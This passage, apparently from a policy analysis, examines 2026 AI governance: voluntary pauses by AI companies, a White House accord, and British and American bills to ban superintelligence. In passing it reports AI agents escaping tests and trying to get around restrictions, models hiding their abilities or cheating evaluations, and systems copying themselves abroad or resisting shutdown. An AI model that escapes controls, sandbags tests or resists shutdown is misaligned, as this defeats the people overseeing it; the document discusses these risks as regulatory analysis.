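Between OpenAI's two pauses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Employees of AI companies took up the same theme in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

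AI companies that agree to pause together may break competition law, which generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Amodei's essay and Anthropic's version 3.0 both start from the problem that one company can't safely stop alone. If companies can't agree to stop together either, only a government can solve the problem.

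*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting with the leading AI companies in early August that was meant to end confusion about the rules for frontier models. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

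The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team to make sure the controls work and to fix problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board to oversee both

These checks are aimed at what had gone wrong that summer. But they set no threshold at which a company must stop, so in that respect the accord is weaker than what either company promised in 2023. It says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Trump called it "morally binding", and the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

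Officials and the companies added some dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by the end of 2026 they would form the internal teams and hire auditors to check their controls. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim to" meet by the same date.

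The Federal Trade Commission may matter more. It is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that advertises a safety promise and then ignores it might have deceived its customers. A deception case would punish a company for breaking its promise, but it wouldn't stop a company from openly withdrawing one, as Anthropic did.

### Whether the voluntary limits worked

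The best evidence for voluntary limits is how quickly the companies acted. OpenAI stopped nearly all work on its most capable models within days of the September incident. By comparison, the EU took about eleven months, which was fast by its own standards, to ban AI systems that undress people in photographs. OpenAI also gave up a training run and a planned release, which must have been expensive. Anthropic paused in August although no pledge required it to.

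The old pledge probably did some good too. Anthropic says the pledge led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological requests, and that level 3 safeguards proved affordable. A rule that gets a company to build safeguards in time to avoid a pause has worked rather well.

However, most of the pauses followed a break-in or an escape, whereas an if-then commitment is meant to trigger a pause beforehand. The first round of fixes also didn't prevent another failure two months later. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, told reporters in September that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or put a bandage on the problem and resume as soon as it could. It resumed six days after announcing the pause. Eleven days may have been enough to fix the particular flaws, but it is hard to believe that anyone learned in that time why models keep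 trying to get around their restrictions. OpenAI's training already penalised that behaviour when the September agent did it.

These incidents caused fairly limited damage, but the companies wrote their thresholds for harms such as a pandemic, and a pause after such a harm would come too late.

The pauses were also too short to test the companies' resolve. A company that stops for two weeks loses money but probably doesn't lose its lead. It might lose its lead in a year-long pause, if a rival needs about a year to catch up, as estimated. Anthropic has now said in writing that it won't promise to hold back once its lead is gone. Its policy also recommends that third parties oversee all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. Several legislators drew a stronger conclusion from the same incidents and proposed banning the most dangerous systems.

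## The British bill to ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to make developing artificial superintelligence a crime in the United Kingdom. It would ban superintelligence permanently and let ministers adjust the rules on technology that might lead to it. UK Parliament (2026) listed the proposal as a Ten Minute Rule motion, a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel told the Commons that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control".

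The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). A May 2026 version, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses. The group published the bill again on 7 September (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), and Parliament lists it as bill 4288. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted that week matches the May draft except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities". The central clause therefore seems almost unchanged since May, though other details may differ.

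### What the bill forbids

Under Clause 1, the Act's purposes are to prevent superintelligence in the UK, monitor and restrict its precursors, and make "demonstrable progress" towards an international ban.

Clause 3 defines a superintelligence by outcome, as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition includes no comparison with human intelligence, whereas the American bill, as the Los Angeles Times reported, also covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability.

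Clause 7 makes it an offence to intentionally do something designed to develop a superintelligence or to help others develop one. Doing so with "reckless disregard" for the risk is also an offence, and clause 9 forbids deploying or operating such a system. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would have to order the model and every copy of it destroyed unless investigators needed them.

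This is a hard prohibition. A developer who intended to build a superintelligence couldn't defend itself by showing that the system was meant to bring benefits, or that the work followed a voluntary safety code like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for themselves. A developer accused of recklessness could cite extra precautions meant to avoid creating a superintelligence, but not precautions meant to keep one under control.

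The bill therefore sets no condition for lifting the ban. A company with an excellent safety case would have no authority to submit it to, and only a new Act of Parliament could make its system legal. ControlAI, which drafted the bill, could reply that nobody has such a safety case, so Parliament can consider the question when somebody does.

Employees could also be liable, because Clause 22 treats anyone partly responsible for a company's offence as having committed it too. To avoid liability, an engineer would have to show that they lacked intent, couldn't reasonably have known what the work would contribute to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. That is a demanding standard for a junior programmer working on one part of a large model. It would also give staff a strong reason to ask questions early.

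### The precursors

The draft sorts precursors into resources, skills and accelerants.

The draft bill defines a resource as a measurable, essential input to building a superintelligence. The Home Secretary, who holds most of the powers in the draft, would have to list compute, meaning the capacity of specialised AI hardware, as a resource. Designated suppliers, such as large cloud companies, would have to record who uses their computing capacity, how much they use and, as far as the suppliers know, what for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The draft sets no compute threshold above which training becomes illegal.

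A skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

Each counts only if the system can do it without meaningful human direction. A person who merely carries out the system's instructions doesn't count as directing it.

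The draft would require developers to take precautions against "material improvements" in these skills, meaning increases that an expert would consider meaningful. Because it sets no maximum level, this is closer to a freeze than to a red line. Developers would have to filter training data, make sure that training doesn't reward the forbidden skills, and watch for harmless abilities that carry over into dangerous ones. Those abilities might include most of what a good programming model learns.

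An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more feasible. The only accelerant the Home Secretary must list is AI research done by AI systems with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research without a human approving them before each important stage. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 left open whether a person must approve every step of self-improvement or only the project, whereas ControlAI's draft requires approval at every important stage.

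Clause 14 would make it a crime to pursue this kind of research, with the same penalties as building a superintelligence. The clause could affect companies immediately, because the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, told the prime minister in November that developers were already using AI to build their next models. A company that lets AI agents choose and run experiments overnight might have to assign a researcher to approve the experiments.

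### What a minister could change without a new Act

Parliament would fix the ban, the definition of superintelligence and the items that the Home Secretary must list. Most of the rest could change through regulations or orders.

| What the Home Secretary could do | Parliament's check |
|---|---|
| Add resources other than compute | Takes effect unless either house votes it down |
| Add skills or accelerants | Both houses must approve |
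| Set, tighten or loosen developers' precautions | Takes effect unless either house votes it down, but the Home Secretary must publish the reasoning first |
| Set the maximum fines for ignoring those precautions | Takes effect unless either house votes it down |
| Order a company to stop an activity | No vote |

One of the better ideas in the draft bill is to make the government justify its precautions, as lawmakers usually ask developers to do. The Home Secretary would have to publish an explanation of how each precaution is supposed to reduce the risk, why together they are adequate, and why they go no further than necessary, and review it at least every six months.

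Ministers could also weaken the law without repealing anything. A Home Secretary who wanted to attract AI companies couldn't legalise superintelligence, but could write very light precautions and set low fines.

The Home Secretary might weaken the bill even more by doing nothing. A skill or accelerant counts in law only once the Home Secretary has described it in regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for these. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent. If the regulations weren't ready by then, the ban on superintelligence would apply, but the offence of pursuing an accelerant would cover nothing. The EU had a similar problem when its technical standards were late.

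The draft sets a six-month deadline for a scheme to protect developers who report accidental breaches. For up to three months, then, a company that found its model had become unexpectedly good at hacking could risk prosecution by reporting it. The draft also has a few errors to fix. For example, the clause on fines for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, so read literally it penalises nobody.

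Two kinds of order would let the Home Secretary act quickly. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone is breaking the law or is likely to, and that continuing the activity could contribute to a superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length for these notices. An emergency direction is for models whose precursor skills are approaching a level that threatens national security, and it doesn't require a breach. It lasts up to six months at a time, about twice as long as a final order under the FRONTIER Act. To renew it, the Home Secretary would have to check that the danger remained and give Parliament the reasons.

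Inspectors could test a model themselves and forbid its developer from watching the test or keeping its details. This should make it harder for the developer to train the model to pass.

### Testing the definition before the system acts

If the Home Office suspected that a new model was a superintelligence, its inspectors could build a copy of a police force's computer network and test whether the model could take it over. If the model succeeded, the inspectors would know that it could defeat one authority's computers under test conditions, but not whether it could neutralise the police, let alone the army.

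Whether a model counts as a superintelligence under the bill depends on how many copies are running, how much money and machinery they control, whom they can persuade, and how good the country's defences are. None of these is a property of the model. In principle, the same model could be legal in a laboratory but count as a superintelligence after a million people download it or a ministry connects it to the payment system. It might become legal again when the ministry improves its security.

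Clause 3 also doesn't specify whether inspectors should judge a model with its safeguards on or off. A company could argue that a model with safeguards can't damage anything. The government could reply that the word "capabilities" covers what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

The definition may also cover fairly ordinary systems. In November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that attackers had used AI tools, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Hardly anyone would call such a tool a superintelligence. But clause 3 doesn't require the system to act by itself, so a tool that lets criminals disable a department could arguably "render ineffective" part of the government. The requirement of serious damage to national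 security would probably exclude this attack, though perhaps not a much worse one.

A model's failure on the test would prove even less, since a model able to subvert the intelligence services might well hide its abilities. According to Mondaq (2026), AISI's research on models that go outside their instructions suggests that such cheating could become harder to detect as models improve.

A developer probably couldn't know in advance whether its next model would meet the definition, except in extreme cases such as a small model that sorts photographs, which clearly wouldn't. For the most capable models, the first conclusive evidence that one met the definition might be that it attacked the authorities.

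The offence of developing a superintelligence partly avoids this problem, because a prosecutor wouldn't need a finished system or a test result showing that one exists. Evidence of the company's aims would matter most in proving intent, and some companies openly say they want to build superintelligence. A company could still answer that its superintelligence will obey the authorities and so isn't the kind that clause 3 describes. Recklessness depends on whether a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have gone ahead. Proving intent or recklessness still requires some idea of what counts as a superintelligence.

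### Whether the precursors would catch it earlier

The precursor rules are ControlAI's main answer to this difficulty. If the law has already stopped a developer from making a model better at hacking, nobody has to establish that the model could defeat the army.

Under the draft bill, if someone's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the person ignored the risk or unreasonably went ahead. If the person had also broken the precaution rules in a relevant way, that would prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Training a model specifically to improve one of the four precursor skills would count as helping to develop a superintelligence.

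This makes enforcement far more practical, since inspectors can measure hacking ability on set tasks. But it also covers much useful work. Suppose a company trains a model to find flaws in hospital software so that engineers can repair them. The model will probably also get better at breaking into hospital systems. The company could argue that it designed the training for defence, and a court might agree, but its lawyers would still worry about a charge that carries a life sentence.

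Skills at hacking, persuasion and making money can emerge from general training, so a rule against improving them could also prohibit training better general models. Supporters of the bill may be content with that. The draft does, however, require the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk. A court could use this to protect low-risk research, but it is unclear how much frontier research it would protect.

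The rule on automated research is easier to enforce because an inspector can check a company's records to see whether a person approved each experiment. The rule can also apply before there is clear evidence that companies are reaching recursive self-improvement. This matters because AISI warned in a letter to Burnham that such evidence "may only become available once it is already under way" (Self, 2026).

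The rule on automated research has a weakness, which is that human approval can become a formality. For the four skills, the draft does not count human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but this rule has no such wording. A company might therefore stay within the law by having a tired researcher approve two hundred experiments in one morning.

### Development abroad

The offences cover only activities carried out in the UK, including projects with a substantial part of their technical or organisational work there. Google DeepMind might break the law by running a project from its London headquarters, even if the chips were in America. The offences would not apply to a company that did all its work in California.

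The bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Clause 32 calls for a treaty with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join, but ministers could meet their duty to seek a treaty even if none were ever agreed. They would have to convene or co-host an international meeting at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament. They would also have to plan what the armed forces, police and intelligence services should do if somebody built a superintelligence anyway, and rehearse those plans every six months.

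### The letter and the government's refusal

By July more than 125 lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers among the signatories, as well as Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others.

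The government said the bill was not the right approach and that it was instead "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In July a minister had told the House of Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill" and relying on AISI to understand what models could do (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

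Burnham sounded much more worried by 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He proposed four international guardrails, covering human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards well before the summit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

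The government can fairly argue that a British ban wouldn't stop American or Chinese companies. But its own plan depends on the agreement of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for guardrails, and it places no new limits on anyone for at least a year. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's letter, which says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems.

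Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on Friday 13 November. The outcome is unclear, but the bill probably stalled. Backbench bills without government support often get no debate on these Fridays, and a single MP's objection can then block them. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had also predicted that this one was unlikely to get much further.

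### An emergency switch or a regulator

In the summer Sobel also proposed a smaller measure, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is a government bill and therefore much more likely to become law. The amendment would have let a minister shut down British data centres as a last resort in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

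The amendment defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This definition is narrower than clause 3 of the ban, because the system must act by itself and be able to do all three things. Sobel accepted that a shutdown power had limits but thought it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

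Members of the House of Lords then proposed their own version, which covered AI systems as well as data centres when a problem posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The Cabinet Office rejected it, telling the BBC that Britain couldn't "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. That is true of models running abroad, but it is little reason to leave a dangerous one running in Britain. Timing is a more serious problem, because a minister can use an emergency switch only after noticing the emergency, and by then the system may have copied itself abroad.

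The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants officials to be able to intervene earlier. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and then representatives of four leading developers, as described in its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

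Developers told the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce that limit.

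| Route | What it would forbid in advance | What officials could stop | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence, and AI research by AI without human approval | Work that breaks the law, or models nearing a dangerous level of skill | No government support |
| Shutdown amendments | Nothing | Data centres, and in the Lords version AI systems, in an emergency | Government opposed |
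| Business committee's proposal | Harmful misuse of AI, and whatever ministers later define as unacceptable | Risky training, releases and services | Recommended for the next session of Parliament |
| Burnham's plan | Nothing yet | Nothing new yet | G20 agreement planned for November 2027 |

The committee's regulator might have been more useful than Sobel's ban in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Those agents were probably not a superintelligence under clause 3, but a regulator could have halted the testing without deciding whether they were. Under Sobel's bill, the Home Secretary could have tried issuing an emergency direction if the work was in Britain. But the regulator would have no fixed ban to rely on, and companies could lobby both it and the ministers who set its limits.

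Sobel doesn't treat these routes as alternatives. He chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) six days after he introduced his bill. The committee wants a general AI Act with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single oversight body that could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones. It also wants to ban some uses, including subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*.

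Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one body could understand every industry that uses AI. They also point out that an Act would take time to draft and implement, so it can't deal with immediate risks. Sobel's ban would be quicker to pass if the government wanted it, but the Home Secretary would then still have to write the rules meant to catch a superintelligence early.

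## The American bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill in Washington five days before Alex Sobel introduced a similar one in the House of Commons. Both bills would ban superintelligence permanently. The American bill would also halt work on models above a fixed amount of training compute, whereas ControlAI's British draft sets no such limit.

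Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 and 24 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would start by banning superintelligence and certain dangerous capabilities outright. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Adaptive regulation would then begin, with the department approving advanced systems one at a time.

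The sponsors say they are holding companies to their own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they quote pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if safeguards fell behind, and complain that none has taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". That was unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both paused some training in August. The sponsors could have made the stronger point that Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge in February.

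### How the definition changed in three weeks

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their one-page summary published with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed that performance. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the introduced text in much the same way.

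| | Summary of 3 September | Sponsors' description of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them |
| At how much | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Or able to | Disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

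A system needs to meet only one half of the definition, either the comparison with people or the ability to do enormous harm.

Dropping "undermining" from the second half is an important change, because a model that writes very persuasive election propaganda could arguably undermine a government but is far from able to overthrow one. The second half still has the same weakness as clause 3 of the British draft, since nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity.

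### Whether the ban would cover models already on sale

On the day the sponsors announced their bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, Astra matched people across a broad range of tasks, and the bill's wording of 3 September would have banned it.

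The later definition makes this less likely, but it does not specify which people the system has to exceed. Suppose examiners compare a model with experienced professionals on 100 mental tasks, and it does better on 40, equally well on 35 and worse on 25. The earlier definition would probably cover the model, because it matches or exceeds the professionals on 75 tasks. The later one would not, because the model exceeds them on fewer than half. If the examiners compared it with average adults instead, the model might do better on 80 tasks and count as a superintelligence even under the later definition.

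The choice of tasks also matters, because today's models are much better at programming than at some other tasks, and an examiner could treat programming as one domain or divide it into twenty.

The sponsors probably borrowed "match or exceed" from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. In that bill, a superintelligence must also be able to work by itself for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control, so a model that only equals people at most tasks would not qualify. The summary of 3 September required only the comparison with people, which made its definition far broader.

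The sponsors don't seem to want to ban today's chatbots. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and American courts tend to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. But the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a company whose best model might count as one would want a clearer answer about whether the ban covers it.

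### Dangerous capabilities short of superintelligence

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions.

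It is less clear how absolute this ban would be. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. According to their one-page summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands. A developer could probably accept an order to remove an ability, but under a ban it would be breaking the law as soon as the ability appeared.

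Read literally, a ban on the capacity to deceive humans would cover almost every chatbot, because a model that can play a liar in a story can write a convincing lie. A sensible rule would cover only models that mislead their developers or inspectors, as the Beijing scientists proposed in 2024. "Uplift" also needs a threshold, because test results can be ambiguous, as Anthropic's were on biological risk.

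When test results are unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A prosecutor who accuses a company of building a banned system has to prove that the system has the banned capability, so the uncertainty favours the company. Once the approval system starts, the company has to satisfy the department, and the same results could keep its model off the market.

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as happening "without human input". If that is the legal test, a company could try to meet it by having an employee approve work that AI agents had planned and carried out. The British draft is stricter here because it requires approval before each important stage.

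### A pause at the scale of GPT-4

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That is twice the amount at which the pause would begin. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models of roughly this scale. The pause would therefore stop companies from training new models with as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI finished more than three years before Sanders introduced the bill.

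The American pause would apply to some much smaller developers than California's SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. For a rough estimate, suppose that a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Ten thousand of these chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days for about $14 million, and 100,000 chips would do so in less than three days.

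The EU uses the same threshold, but the American pause attaches a much heavier restriction to it. This creates a wide safety margin and also stops many models that closely resemble ones already on sale.

The pause would start as soon as the bill became law. Developers could keep training models that use fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which should include most specialised systems for tasks such as reading medical scans. They could presumably also keep running existing services, except any that relied on a banned system.

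Further training of models already above the threshold is a harder case. Developers keep adjusting models after release, partly to fix safety problems. If this counts as developing an advanced system, a strict pause would also stop the fixes. The one-page summary doesn't define development. Lawmakers would want to allow changes that only make a model safer, but inspectors would struggle to tell these from other changes, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

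Neither the summary nor the September press release mentions any duty to spend the freed computing power on safety research. In Gan's model, spending it that way greatly affects how much anyone learns during a pause.

Under the House version, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold once a year, but nobody could make the first adjustment until the department had a head. The threshold might therefore stay at 10²⁵ for much of the pause, when it matters most.

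### Charters and approvals after the pause

Once the pause ended, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter, which is a licence from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it publicly. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department.

A company that wanted to train a model with 10²⁶ operations would first get its charter and submit its plan. Officials would monitor the model during training. If it was good at breaking into computer systems, they would supervise the removal of that ability. However, developers can't always tell whether they have removed an ability or only taught the model to hide it. The company would then apply for approval to release the model. After release, the department could order the company to disconnect the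 model from the internet, change it or disable it.

The company would have to wait for approval, unlike under the FRONTIER Act, so an overworked department would delay releases even if it refused none.

A company may keep its most capable model for internal use, which can also be dangerous. The department would supervise frontier systems throughout their life cycle, so it could monitor such a model even though the model wouldn't need approval for public deployment.

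This third stage gives officials wide discretion. A department could claim to be following the Act whether it rejected every plan, which would in effect continue the pause, or approved everything short of superintelligence.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The government could also withdraw a company's authorisation or seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation.

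According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms would apply to reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and by people unaffiliated with a company. That seems to spare most ordinary engineers, who would face more pressure under the British draft.

The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary applies that maximum to anyone who tries to violate or get around "the pauses and prohibitions". An executive who recklessly broke the pause to train a fairly ordinary model could therefore face the same maximum sentence as one who built a superintelligence. The first case would also be far easier to prove, because prosecutors could count the computing operations used in training.

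Prosecutors might hesitate to dissolve a company such as Google, whose services hospitals and governments rely on. In 2002 a criminal conviction destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs. Afterwards, American prosecutors became more willing to settle with large companies. Losing a charter or a valuable model is a less dramatic penalty, but companies might take it more seriously because the government could actually impose it.

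### Bills that begin with testing or emergency powers

Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the government to measure the danger before deciding what to ban. Under their Risk Evaluation Act, the Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to create a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the minimum fine for not complying as $1 million a day, which is California's maximum for an entire violation.

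Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the government their code, training data, model weights (the parameters adjusted during training) and architecture, according to LegisTrack.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025) has the stated purpose of ensuring that Congress regulates AI "on the basis of empirical testing". Within 360 days, the Secretary would recommend a permanent framework to Congress. The Secretary could also propose a different definition of an advanced system. The programme would develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", according to the U.S. Senate text. Testing AI before regulating it can therefore lead to a measure at least as drastic as a ban.

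The federal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, the pause on advanced AI development would continue if Congress did nothing.

The AI Kill Switch Act is based on emergency powers instead of a permanent ban, and it has the same timing problem as the British shutdown amendments.

Obernolte and Trahan's (2026) *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June, takes the same approach as their later FRONTIER Act. Among other terms, it defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. That phrase implies that a developer can reduce a catastrophic risk enough to go ahead. Sanders and Casar don't accept this for superintelligence, but they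 allow that it may be possible for less powerful systems.

The thresholds make a large practical difference:

| Operations used in training | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | No pause | Not covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Work stops until the department is ready | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Work stops until the department is ready | Developer must take part in federal testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits |

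Congress could combine the first two bills. Government scientists could test existing models while developers waited, and the new department could base its rules on the results. This would partly answer the objection that nobody learns during a ban, although tests of existing models might reveal little about much stronger ones.

### Lost benefits and a slow department

Opponents worry about the benefits people would miss during a pause. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has expressed excitement about possible "medical breakthroughs". This is a good answer for small medical models, but it doesn't help much with general-purpose models above the threshold, which scientists also use. The loss would be the difference between what existing models can do and what their successors could have done during the pause, so it would depend heavily on how long the pause lasts.

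The permanent ban could forgo much greater benefits if people eventually learned to control superintelligence. Some supporters of the bill acknowledge these possible benefits. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", as the Los Angeles Times reported. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". Taken literally, that supports an interim limit. Sanders and Casar could answer that Congress can always repeal a permanent ban, but companies would have to persuade a majority of Congress before building superintelligence.

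Another objection is that officials would have little reason to finish the new department quickly. In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency than a cabinet department. Republican senators who wanted to change its structure refused to confirm a director, so it had no confirmed director until July 2013. A similar dispute over the head of the AI department could keep thousands of researchers idle. Stan also reports that the department must be "fully staffed" before the pause can end. Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so under a strict reading the pause might never end.

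AI companies have more influence than the tuberculosis researchers whose grants have been frozen since 2025. The companies and their investors would press the president and Congress to fill the posts. This pressure makes an endless pause less likely but increases the risk that a president who wants AI to advance quickly will appoint officials to write very light rules.

Congress could fix some of these problems by setting a deadline for the rules and replacing "fully staffed" with a minimum number of qualified inspectors. The department would still need a separate test of whether the rules worked. Otherwise, the pause would end on schedule whether or not they did.

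### The argument about China

According to the Los Angeles Times, one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China could continue while the United States slows down. President Trump made this argument at the United Nations on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the full bill, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Trump's argument holds only if the first country to build a superintelligence can control it. The sponsors believe that nobody can. If they are right, that country would lose along with everyone else. Whether a superintelligence can be controlled is the main question in dispute, and better information about China wouldn't settle it.

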